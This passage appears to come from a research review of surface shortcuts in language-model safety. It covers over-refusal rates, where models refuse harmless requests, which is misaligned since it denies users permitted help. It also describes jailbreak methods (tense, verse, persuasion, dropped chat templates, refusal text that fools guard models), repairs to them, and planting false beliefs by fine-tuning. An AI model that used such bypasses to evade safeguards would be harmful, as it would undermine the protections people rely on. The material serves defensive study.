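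| Shortcut | Most capable systems tested | Where researchers looked for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence templates that lower refusals | OLMo-2-7B, plus one example on GPT-4o-mini | Training data of OLMo-2 |
| Past tense | GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Retraining of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Other grammatical forms | Open models of up to 70 billion parameters | Open models, mainly Gemma-2 2B |
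| Missing chat template | Open models of up to 14 billion parameters | The same models |
| Refusal language in guard models | Open guards of up to 8 billion parameters | The same guards and their training data |
| Text that imitates a trusted role | Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others | Open models |
| Verse | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not yet examined |
| Persuasion | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash | Not yet examined |

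Only the imitation of trusted roles has been tested on leading models from 2026, and attackers' success rates in those tests were often high. The poetry study is the best evidence that a change of style can defeat leading commercial models from 2025, though some providers' models resisted well.

The refusal-language shortcut in guard models is probably the most important one to test on current systems, because much of those systems' recent progress comes from separate classifiers.

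### When the jailbreak works but the answer doesn't

A model can stop refusing and still give a vague or incorrect answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures how much usefulness an attack costs. Researchers can't easily check answers to truly harmful requests, so the study made Llama 3.1 70B refuse questions with known answers, such as school maths problems, and then jailbroke it. The tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost when a jailbreak succeeds:

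jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after jailbreak) / original accuracy

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly before it learns to refuse them. A jailbreak then gets an answer to 80% of the questions (the attack success rate), and 60% of those answers are correct. The tax is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9, or about 33%, and the attacker gets a correct answer to only 48% of the questions (0.8 × 0.6).

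Some attacks probably reduce the quality of a model's answers more than others. Turning a command into a question leaves the request easy to understand, so it might have little effect, while a dense metaphor might lead the model to answer a different question. Neither the poetry study nor the persuasion study measured this loss of quality. Bisconti and colleagues counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe even if the answer contained no instructions, so fewer than 43% of the verse prompts may have produced useful help. Meincke and colleagues required specific details such as quantities for full compliance, but a model can make those up.

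### Grading a jailbreak by what it adds

The attack success rate also ignores what an attacker could have obtained elsewhere. In Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the head of FAR.AI and his co-authors complain that AI companies dispute the severity of the jailbreaks that outsiders report to them. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft method for grading severity in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes its four scores, each from 0 to 3:

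| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs guidance from an expert | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs large resources or special access | Anyone can look it up |

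Capability gain and scope measure severity, and ease of discovery and ease of deployment measure likelihood. The framework adds the four scores to give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling on that rating. The ceiling matters for surface shortcuts because a simple rewording might score 3 each for discovery, deployment and scope, or 9 points out of 12, even if the answers were no better than those of a freely available model. With a capability gain of 0, it should not get a high rating.

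The Fable 5 bypass shows why companies would want such a rule. Techzine considered the bypass minor because weaker models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes. Anthropic proposed a similar framework after the bypass. Tom's Hardware notes the resemblance but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version.

The baseline for capability gain rises as other models and tools improve, so a jailbreak's rating can fall even if no one has fixed the weakness. The Forum still expects developers to handle jailbreaks rated 0 through their ordinary policies and security ratings. It is taking comments on the draft until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then.

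## What repairs achieve and what they break

A shortcut often gives the right answer. If a model refuses harmful commands partly because they are phrased as commands, a repair that stops it from relying on grammar may lead it to obey some that it used to refuse. An evaluation of a repair therefore has to test the attack it targets, as well as the attacks that failed and the harmless requests that the model answered before the repair.

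### Adding more varied safety examples

The most direct repair is to break the spurious correlation in the training data. *Mood Matters* tested this on Llama-3.1 8B, starting from the base model so that earlier refusal training couldn't interfere. It fine-tuned three versions on a tenth of Tulu-3's supervised data, after cutting the share of safety examples from 10% to 1% to limit over-refusal. The first version had no safety examples, the second had safety examples phrased as commands, and the third had the same kind of examples reworded into many grammatical forms. The table gives ASR@10.

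| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalised | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

Safety examples phrased as commands barely protected the model from conditional requests, whose success rate fell only from 90% to 85%. Mixed examples lowered that rate to 8%, but the rate for commands rose from zero to 23%. The worst-case rate therefore fell from 85% to 23%, not to 8% as the paper's introduction states.

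The researchers offer two possible reasons for the rise. Most of the other training data still consisted of commands the model should obey, and the mixed version had fewer safety examples phrased as commands. If eight forms shared the examples equally, only one example in eight would be a command. A developer could test the second reason by keeping all the original commands and adding the reworded examples. The researchers also think the effect might weaken with more training data, since they used only a tenth of the collection.

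An attacker who tried all eight forms of each request on the repaired model would succeed on at least 23% of requests, and on about 63% if success in one form were independent of success in the others. The true figure is probably between the two, because some requests are easier to get through in any form. On the version trained only on commands, the same attacker would succeed on at least 85% of requests, so the repair helps at either figure.

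The same model reworded the training and test requests into the same forms, so the experiment doesn't show how the repaired model would handle a form it wasn't trained on, such as verse. The researchers also dropped training requests that the rewording model refused to reword in five tries, which may have removed some of the most harmful ones.

General ability hardly changed, with differences of −0.9 to +2.7 points on four benchmarks. The results table doesn't include refusals of harmless requests. This is a serious omission because the retraining that stopped past-tense attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo also sharply increased such refusals.

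The researchers present the retraining as a test of what causes the weakness, and doubt that anyone could build a dataset without biases. They also tested an existing defence, *circuit breakers*, which trains a model to scramble its internal representation of a harmful request. On Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, it worked well on harmful requests phrased as commands. When the requests took other grammatical forms, the models mostly gave ordinary refusals, so the scrambling seems to depend on grammar. The models also refused more of the harmless requests that sound harmful.

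### Penalising reliance on words and templates

DeShortcut-Align, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, targets alarming words and the chat template. It has three stages.

The first stage looks for the words that most affect refusals. The researchers take a harmful request and a refusal that the model has written for it. They replace one token of the request at a time with a neutral mask and measure how much the probability of that refusal changes. The *token sensitivity score* of token xᵢ is

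TSS(xᵢ) = | average of [ log P(yₜ | request with xᵢ masked) − log P(yₜ | full request) ] |

where the average runs over the tokens yₜ of the refusal. They compute the score for the bare request, for the request with the basic chat markers and for the request with the full template, then average the three. Suppose that masking "exploit" cuts the probability of every refusal token from 0.9 to 0.45. Its score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If masking "the" cuts the probability only to 0.89, its score is about 0.01.

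A high score means that a word affects refusal, but some words should affect it. For example, masking the one word that makes a request harmful would also change the probability of a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the high-scoring words only as candidates.

In the second stage, GPT-4o writes harmless requests around the high-scoring words, and DeepSeek-R1 writes helpful answers to them. The supervised training set combines 627 of these harmless requests with 1,000 harmful ones. For reinforcement learning on the 7B model, the researchers used 220 harmless and 400 harmful requests. A judge rewarded the model for helping with the harmless requests and refusing the harmful ones, so a model that refused every request that mentioned "exploit" would now lose reward.

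The third stage deals with the template. During supervised training, the model processes each harmful example twice, the second time with its attention to the template tokens blocked. If X is the normal input, X′ is the blocked version and y is the safe answer, the loss is

L = −log P(y | X) − α log P(y | X′)

The second term is the *consistency loss*, and the researchers set its weight α to 0.5. Suppose the model gives the safe answer with probability 0.9 when it can see the template and 0.3 when it can't. The first term is about 0.11 and the second, after weighting, is about 0.60, so training mostly pushes the model to give the same answer without the template. In reinforcement learning, y is the model's own answer. The consistency loss applies only if the judge has scored that answer as safe, and the researchers cap the loss so that it doesn't outweigh the reward.

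The two headline results for the 7B model come from different versions of the method. The supervised version reduced the template gap from 12.8 to 3.6 points, and the reinforcement learning version reduced over-refusal from 74% to 31%. The table compares standard safety training with the repaired version for all the main models. The rates without the template are averages over the three test sets.

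| Model | Training | Defence with template | Defence without | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | supervised | 90.2% → 86.1% | 77.4% → 82.5% | 48.7% → 33.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | reinforcement | 99.9% → 97.1% | 93.4% → 93.4% | 74.3% → 31.0% |
| DeepSeek 14B | supervised | 95.4% → 88.6% | 87.8% → 84.7% | 45.0% → 22.7% |
| DeepSeek 14B | reinforcement | 99.5% → 95.0% | 87.9% → 91.3% | 42.3% → 20.3% |
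| Qwen3-4B | supervised | 94.8% → 88.1% | 79.0% → 75.2% | 43.0% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | reinforcement | 99.6% → 98.3% | 86.1% → 92.9% | 34.0% → 18.7% |

Over-refusal fell substantially in every row. The template gap is a less reliable measure of success, because it also shrinks when a model defends less well with the template. Under reinforcement learning, the 7B model defended against 93.4% of template-free requests before and after the repair, so its gap narrowed only because its defence with the template got worse. In the supervised versions of the 14B model and Qwen3-4B, the gap narrowed even though defence got worse with and without the template.

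The repair did better in other settings. Under reinforcement learning, it raised template-free defence by 3 points on the 14B model and 7 points on Qwen3-4B. In three supervised runs on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, average defence without the template rose from 61.5% to 73.3%, while defence with the template stayed at about 85%. The reinforcement-learning versions also kept more of the models' general ability than standard training did. Raising the weight of the consistency loss fivefold on the 7B model cut the remaining gap from 3.6 to 1.7 points but lowered the score on a set of hard maths problems from 92.4% to 88.6%.

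Including harmless examples at all seems to have mattered more for reducing over-refusal than which words they contained. In a supervised test on the 7B model, without the consistency loss, harmless examples built around high-scoring words cut over-refusal from 48.7% to 28.0%. Examples built around randomly chosen words cut it to 35.3%, about two-thirds of the same improvement. Safety fell further with the random words, with defence at 80.2% instead of 85.9%.

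### When fixing one shortcut exposes another

Liu and colleagues also applied each half of the repair to the 7B model separately.

| Repair | Supervised: template gap | Supervised: over-refusal | Reinforcement: template gap | Reinforcement: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 48.7% | 6.5 | 74.3% |
| Alarming words only | 14.4 | 28.0% | 12.9 | 28.7% |
| Template only | 4.8 | 48.0% | 2.6 | 70.0% |
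| Both | 3.6 | 33.7% | 3.6 | 31.0% |

Under reinforcement learning, fixing only the keyword shortcut doubled the template gap. This time the larger gap reflects a real loss of protection, because defence without the template fell from 93.4% to 85.5%. The gap grew even larger during the full training, peaking at about 65 points before the researchers switched on the consistency loss in the second pass through the data.

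Vision researchers had already seen something similar. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) documented that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can amplify its reliance on another, according to *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026). The 2023 study's UrbanCars benchmark tests two shortcuts at once, a picture's background and a second object that tends to appear with the car. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, lists how shortcuts influence one another as an open problem. The review *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that a model may replace one shortcut with another that nobody knows about, which a test for known shortcuts would miss.

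Alavi gives an explanation in which the model doesn't have to rely more heavily on anything. In his simplified linear model, each feature has a strength, which he calls its salience. The intended feature has strength s_c, and the decision is correct when the margin M is above zero:

M = s_c + (strengths of unrepaired shortcuts that point the right way) − (strengths of unrepaired shortcuts that point the wrong way)

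To apply this to refusals, suppose that the harm in a request has strength 3, the template has strength 4 and alarming words have strength 2. The table shows the margin for a harmful request when an attacker removes the template, the alarming words or both. Each cue the attacker removes counts towards answering.

| The attacker removes | No repair | Words repaired | Template repaired | Both repaired |
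|---|---|---|---|---|
| the template | 1 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| alarming words | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| both | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Before any repair, an attack that removes the template fails because the alarming words still push the decision towards refusal. Once the developer repairs the keyword shortcut, those words no longer help and the same attack succeeds, even though the template's strength is still 4. The worst margin still improves from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this model, repairing more shortcuts never lowers worst-case accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in individual cases. Repairing only the template would be enough here, since the harm (3) then outweighs the one remaining shortcut (2). It therefore makes sense to repair the strongest shortcut first.

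The retraining in *Mood Matters* fits this account. The model had been better at refusing harmful requests when they were phrased as commands. Training on mixed examples weakened the role of grammar, so harmful commands succeeded more often, although the worst case improved. The account would be easy to test on the 7B model. If alarming words had been making up for the missing template, the keyword repair should weaken refusals only for harmful requests that contain such words. If the model had instead come to rely more on the template, refusals should also weaken for harmful requests without them. Liu and colleagues' results don't separate requests that contain alarming words from those that don't.

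The explanation may not apply to language models, because they are not linear. In Alavi's simulations, the theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes, but the simulated data fit the theory's assumptions. When he edited only half of the training inputs, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Deep image networks did show the predicted pattern. Shortcuts may also interact in other ways. *MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers, suggests that a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one, and calls for more study of such interactions.

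Alavi's model also puts a limit on errors in the repair data. Developers often have one AI model write the new examples and another check them, and the checker may accept an example whose label is wrong. In refusal training, this could be a harmful request that passes as harmless and comes with a helpful answer. Let p be the share of training examples in which the intended feature points to the right label, and let R be the combined strength of the unrepaired shortcuts. The worst case stays correct as long as the share of bad examples is below

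δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a strength into a probability. Suppose p is 0.95 and two shortcuts are right 80% and 70% of the time. With neither repaired, the limit is about 5%. Repairing the weaker one raises it to 17%, and repairing both raises it to 50%. A partial repair therefore needs cleaner data than a complete one. In the human check of 150 harmless requests written for DeShortcut-Align, about 1% failed, which would be within all three limits, though nobody knows the right values for a real chat model.

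### Does another shortcut remain?

Liu and colleagues claim that their repaired model does not rely on secondary shortcuts. They tested it with three standard attacks, using 100 harmful requests. In PAIR and TAP, a second model keeps rewording the request, while GCG adds a computed string of characters. The repair raised the average defence rate over standard training from 82.7% to 91.7% in the supervised version and from 92.7% to 97.7% with reinforcement learning. They argue that because the attacks work in such different ways, resistance to all three confirms that the model judges intent.

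This is good evidence of better protection, but it doesn't support the claim about shortcuts. A model can keep a shortcut and still pass if none of the attacks exploits it, and none of the three systematically tested grammar, tone or verse. The 100 requests came from AdvBench, whose phrasing was so recognisable that Wang and colleagues' probes could learn to detect it instead of harm. The repaired model still failed to help fully with about a third of the harmless requests containing alarming words. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues say that models may exploit other cues, such as position, response style or dataset quirks.

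The supervised repair could teach the model a new shortcut, which is to refuse whenever the template is missing. The repair applies the consistency loss only to harmful examples, so whenever the template is hidden in training, the right answer is a refusal. Testing harmless requests without the template would show whether the model has learned this shortcut, but the paper reports only one over-refusal rate for each test set.

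### Switching off part of a guard

Feng and colleagues looked for the parts of a guard model that make refusal language seem harmless and switched those parts off, whereas retraining changes the whole model. They added a switch to each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and to each neuron, and kept the guard's weights fixed.

The search divides the components into two groups. With only the first group on, the guard should give its normal verdicts. With only the second on, it should reproduce the shortcut's errors. The researchers minimised

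L = 10 × L_correct + L_shortcut + 10 × L_size

L_correct measures the first group's errors on normal verdicts, L_shortcut measures how badly the second group reproduces the shortcut, and L_size keeps the second group small. For most guards, the search used 300 cases in which an added refusal had changed the verdict from harmful to harmless, along with 150 ordinary refusals and compliant answers. The repair then permanently switched off the second group, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the components. The search takes a few hours on one graphics processor, and the repaired guard runs no slower than before.

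After the repair, the average detection failure rate across seven guards fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on WildGuardTest. It also fell on two datasets that the search had not used, from 20.4% to 4.1% on Aegis2 Test and from 17.0% to 4.0% on BeaverTails. The search used only refusals at the start of a response, but failures with a refusal in the middle or at the end also became rarer. WildGuard improved the most, from 37.7% to 2.9%. When a refusal was added to each harmful response, it detected about 30% of them before the repair and at least 69% afterward. GuardReasoner 1B still had a failure rate of 11.7%.

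The guards could still recognise real refusals. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 87.1 to 86.6 across the five guards that label refusals. WildGuard had a larger drop in the share of real refusals it recognised, from 98.0% to 93.1%.

Some guards also raised more false alarms about harm after the repair. Based on the published scores, false alarms among the 1,406 harmless responses in WildGuardTest rose from about 79 to 168 for Llama Guard 3 1B and from about 29 to 47 for WildGuard. Part of the improvement may therefore come from guards becoming more likely to call any response harmful. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3Guard 8B's failure rate fell from 6.0% to zero while its false alarms rose only from about 69 to 72.

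The failure rate can be misleading by itself because it counts only additional misses, so a guard that catches nothing has a failure rate of zero. In one of the paper's comparisons, switching off only neurons in WildGuard cut the rate to zero, but the guard then caught just 30% of ordinary harmful responses, down from 67%.

Feng and colleagues also used the same three refusal sentences to find the components and to test the repair, so the repaired guards may do worse on other wordings. Trying six sentences instead of three raised the original GuardReasoner 1B's failure rate from 21.7% to 28.1%, but the six-sentence results don't cover the repaired guards.

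### Layered classifiers and rapid retraining

A developer can also leave a shortcut in place and use a classifier to check the model's answers. Suppose a chat model answers 10% of harmful requests, and an attacker gets it to include a refusal in each of those answers. About 7% of harmful requests would still succeed if the original WildGuard checked the answers, and at most about 3% if the repaired version did. More classifiers can lower the figure further if they miss different answers, but false alarms also add up, so two classifiers that each block 3% of harmless answers could together block up to 6%.

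The best public evidence on layered systems in 2026 is mixed. Using known techniques, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI has an automated technique that breaks even the best-defended systems. Both tested whole systems, so their results don't show how much of the protection comes from the classifiers and how much from the chat model's training.

*Rapid retraining* accepts that some attacks will succeed and aims to shorten the time for which they work. The developer collects examples of a new attack, generates variations and trains a classifier or the chat model on them. A narrow repair doesn't need much data, as Feng and colleagues' 450 examples show. Its benefit depends on how quickly attackers find something new. If they need time f to find a working attack, and the developer needs time r to notice and repair it, an attack is available for a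 share of the time equal to

r / (r + f)

One of the models that AISI tested took about seven hours to break. If the developer repaired each attack within a day, attackers would still have a working one 77% of the time. A two-hour repair would cut this to 22%. For the model that took 10 minutes to break, even a two-hour repair would leave an attack available 92% of the time. Layers of defence make attacks take longer to find and rapid retraining makes repairs faster, so each makes the other more useful. These figures assume that every repair stops only one attack and that attackers start again at once. The percentages would be lower if a repair stopped a whole family of attacks.

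Repairs are often narrow, though. When Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist fake chat markers, it remained vulnerable to text that merely sounded like a user.

### Testing against people who know about the repair

A fixed test set can greatly understate how often a repaired system fails. Its attacks date from before the repair, while a real attacker can study the repaired system and look for whatever still works. After being trained to rank sources, GPT-5-Mini failed about twice as often against human testers who adapted their attacks as it did on average across 16 tests.

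A longer list of known shortcuts wouldn't solve this. Alavi notes that two processes can produce identical training data and still differ in which feature is reliable, so the data alone can't reveal every shortcut. He derives a bound on a model's error, but it covers only the changes on the tester's list. People who search freely can find changes that nobody listed. They might try new grammatical forms on the retrained Llama model, or a different form for each request, and they could test the repaired guards with refusals they write themselves. They would need many attempts, and the developer would have to measure over-refusal on the same version of the system.

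The results of such tests can guide the next repair. Alavi's MD-PEEL automates this for images. It compares a model's mistakes with its confident successes, proposes possible shortcuts, and tests whether editing them changes the model's output. With ready-made edits to choose from, it outperformed methods on two benchmarks even though those methods were given information about which examples broke the shortcut. When it had to generate the edits itself, it still outperformed ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but the gains were smaller than with exact edits.

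## Whether pattern failures are harder to fix than knowledge failures

A chatbot that names the wrong capital may have the fact wrong, or it may have the right fact but answer from the sentence pattern of the question. The first error is a *knowledge failure*, which comes from a fact the model lacks or has wrong. The second is a *pattern failure*, which comes from a surface shortcut. Pattern failures also include cases where a shortcut makes the model answer a request it should refuse or refuse one it should answer.

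Correct knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, can also make a model less safe. A jailbreak does much less damage if the model lacks that knowledge, so removing it is an alternative to repairing the model's refusals.

### Supplying or correcting a fact

Suppose a woman named Mara gives up French citizenship and becomes a Japanese citizen, and a developer wants a model to take this into account.

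*Retrieval* leaves the model unchanged. The system stores new facts in a separate memory, searches it when a question arrives, and adds what it finds to the prompt. Finding the right facts is harder for a question like "What is the capital of Mara's country?", which depends on her citizenship without mentioning it. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that splits such questions into simpler ones and looks up the facts step by step. A changed fact can alter every later step, so one missed lookup can make the final answer wrong.

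*Knowledge editing* changes a small part of the model's weights. Most recent methods look for the layer and the token that best control the answer, usually the last token of the subject's name. Let k be the activations for that token as they enter the layer, W the layer's weights, and m the output that would make the model say "Japan". The method then looks for the change Δ that minimises

Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ over the new facts + λ Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ over other text

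For the other text, m is the layer's existing output, so the second sum preserves unrelated behaviour, and λ sets that sum's weight.

The developer can also train the model further on either a few sentences that state the fact or longer documents that assume it.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) lists the usual tests of an edit. *Reliability* means the model answers the original question correctly, *generalisation* means it also answers rephrased versions correctly, and *locality* means it still answers neighbouring questions as it did before.

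### Edited facts outside the sentence that taught them

An edit that passes the reliability test may still fail in other ways. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods on two open models, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. After teaching a model that someone's mother tongue "is English", they had it complete the sentence "The mother language of this person is not". They also taught it that the language "is not English" and had it complete the same sentence without "not". In both cases "English" is the wrong completion. The table gives the range across the nine methods for Llama-3 8B.

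| Dataset | Taught "is", asked "is" | Taught "is", asked "is not" | Taught "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 76–86% |
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 82–92% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 67–82% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 34–56% |

In most of these tests the word "not" made little difference. Liu, Xu and colleagues think the edit ties the subject's name directly to the new answer, because the formula never penalises giving that answer in the wrong place. If so, the edit is a surface shortcut. But their claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong, since ordinary edits on Wiki-CounterFact rarely produced the new answer on the negated sentence. Models may also complete negated sentences badly for facts they learned in pretraining, and the main tables don't include that baseline.

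In their other test, the edited model judges whether a sentence stating the new fact is true or false. On Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer 65% to 94% of the time but judged the statement correctly only 27% to 37% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The correct judgment is always "true", so the edited models apparently still rejected most of the facts they had just learned to repeat.

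Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested whether models can use a new fact as a step towards another one. After fine-tuning, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts, but without reasoning in writing they answered only about 30% of questions like the one about the capital of Mara's country. The fair comparison is with the 51% to 54% that the same models scored on such questions when every fact came from pretraining. In a quarter to a half of the errors, the model gave the intermediate answer, the equivalent of "Japan" when asked for the capital.

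Shi traces this to where the model stores the change. To find the capital, the model needs to have worked out "Mara's country" by its middle layers, but fine-tuning mostly changes what comes out at the end. When Shi replaced the activations for such a phrase with those for the new country, taken from a neutral sentence, accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B rose from at most 28% to about 55%. The proposed repair builds this into training:

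L = L_fact + w × (L_read + L_keep)

L_fact is the ordinary loss on sentences that state the fact. L_read pulls the activations for "Mara's country" towards those for "Japan", and L_keep keeps the activations for the same phrase about other people unchanged. With the combined loss, the models answered 62% to 71% of the questions correctly, more than they did using their own knowledge.

Fine-tuning a model to change a single fact still made it lose many facts about other subjects, such as other people's citizenship. Of those the models had right before, 26% to 42% survived ordinary fine-tuning and 46% to 66% survived Shi's version. The editing method AlphaEdit kept 93% to 99% of them, but its edits depended on the subject's name. When a question described the edited subject instead of naming it, the model answered correctly only 2% to 12% of the time.

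Shi's result comes from a single-author preprint on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but other work is consistent with it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that spreading an edit over several layers improved two-step accuracy by 15.5 points, or 96%, which implies a rise from about 16% to 32%. *EngramEdit* (2026) found that methods with similar success on the edited prompts could differ in how well the model recalled the fact when it was expressed differently. Its own edits helped more on multi-step questions when the model reasoned step by step, presumably because the model then writes down the intermediate fact. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), which trains models to reason with edits, reports about a 10% gain on paraphrases over an earlier reasoning method. The 30% may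 therefore overstate the problem for models that reason before they answer.

The best results come from much more text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents of many types, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

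Models trained this way usually applied the false fact in such tasks. They mostly stuck to it when told that they had been trained on something false, and when another model argued against it for four turns. With a system prompt instead, models applied the false fact in the tasks but abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Models stuck to blatant falsehoods less consistently. One trained on a false law of gravity used it in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one description. Varied examples also helped refusals carry over to other grammatical forms.

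### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

*Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, while *data filtering* removes the relevant documents before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two, using biology knowledge as a stand-in for knowledge useful in biological attacks. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

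Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restore some of them. The procedure took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The standard multiple-choice test used to measure the result has a surface shortcut. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing among the four options gives 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on other subjects showed no clear loss.

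The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. The researchers used circuit breakers, which scramble a model's internal representation of harmful material, as their example of unlearning. Circuit breakers did about as well as filtering at first, but training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid them. This suggests that they had hidden knowledge that the filtered models had never learned.

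Filtering failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, as a search tool might. The filtered models could use it to answer, while models with circuit breakers mostly could not. Combining the two defences covered both cases, but no model withstood an attacker who first retrained it and then supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. They expect good data to be harder for an attacker to get, since the benchmark and the documents they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. They also tested only one subject, on small models without instruction training.

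The strong filter screens documents by their vocabulary, which would be a poor way to screen requests. It works here because losing some harmless biology documents matters little and few people write web pages to get past a training filter.

### Five differences and who chooses the wording

The table compares pattern failures with both knowledge problems.

| | Pattern failures | Missing or wrong facts | Dangerous knowledge |
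|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers list them? | Only the features they think of | Mostly, but each fact has many consequences | By topic, with unclear borders |
| Does one fix cover all wordings? | Rarely | Often not, even for a single fact | Filtering can, until someone supplies the text |
| Does an adversary choose the input? | Yes for refusals and guards, usually not for wrong answers | Usually not | Yes, and with open models the adversary can also retrain |
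| What does the fix damage? | Harmless requests, or attacks that used to fail | Neighbouring facts | Harmless knowledge on nearby subjects |
| How can developers verify it? | By testing attacks, which can't rule out unknown features | With an answer key, new wordings and questions about consequences | By trying to bring the knowledge back, which can't prove that it is gone |

How hard a failure is to fix depends most on whether an adversary is trying to exploit it. A repair that works for 95% of wordings is good enough for a fact but poor for a refusal. A user who wants to know Mara's nationality gets the right answer 95% of the time, and can ask again if the answer looks odd. An attacker who tries 20 wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of success, gets through at least once 64% of the time.

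Comparing jailbreaks with outdated facts mixes two differences: the kind of failure and whether the user is attacking the model. It is fairer to compare an outdated fact with a wrong answer triggered by a sentence pattern, since nobody is attacking in either case. For those failures, the evidence gives little reason to think that patterns are harder to fix. Jailbreaks are better compared with dangerous knowledge, which attackers also try to get from the model. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data has an advantage, because an attacker can't reword a request to obtain something the model never learned. But filtering requires training a new model, and it can't prevent harmful tasks that need no special knowledge, such as writing an abusive message.

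Fixes to facts are also easier to verify than fixes to refusals, because developers can compare the model's output with a known answer. But testing only the original question is not enough, since an edit can pass that test and still fail on negated sentences and two-step questions. Refusals often have no reference answer, and the guard model that grades the responses can rely on shortcuts too.

### An open-ended list and a cheap repair

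The main reason to think pattern failures are harder to fix is that nobody can list them, whereas with a knowledge failure a developer at least knows which fact to correct. Tense, mood, verse and stock phrases are only the surface features researchers have tried. *Mood Matters* suggests restricting which internal signals may influence refusal, but notes that this is difficult because the set of irrelevant features "is unknown". In Zewe's article, Suriyakumar, a researcher on the sentence-template study, calls for defences based on how models learn language instead of "ad hoc solutions" to one weakness after another.

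A second argument that pattern failures are harder to fix is that the model may already recognise the harm in a request it answers. Teaching it more about harm would then be useless, because the fault lies in how it uses what it knows. But existing knowledge could also make the failure easier to fix, because a developer only has to teach the model to act on it, which may take less data than teaching something new. BERT, which probably had the grammar it needed, did well on HANS after a fairly small addition to its training data.

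Known patterns have taken little data to repair. The search that removed most of the refusal-language shortcut from guard models used 450 examples, while Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to implant one fact. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the guard repair had to work for only three known sentences, while the implanted fact had to survive a debate. A fact that only has to come back in familiar wording also takes little data, as Shi's ordinary fine-tuning used one sentence and six paraphrases of it. For both patterns and facts, a narrow repair needs little data, and the amount rises with the number of situations the repair has to cover.

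A wrong fact also has an open-ended set of consequences. Mara's new citizenship affects which passport she carries, where she can vote and which national team she can join, and no developer will test every consequence. But a reasoning model can often work these out once it has the fact, whereas knowing that tense doesn't matter doesn't help it handle verse. Pattern failures are therefore harder to eliminate as a class when someone is searching for new ones, but the evidence doesn't show that any one known pattern is harder to repair than one wrong fact.

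### What probes can show about recognising harm

The idea that models recognise harmful requests even when they fail to refuse them rests partly on evidence from probes. However, the probes that Wang and colleagues tested had mostly learned how their training prompts were worded.

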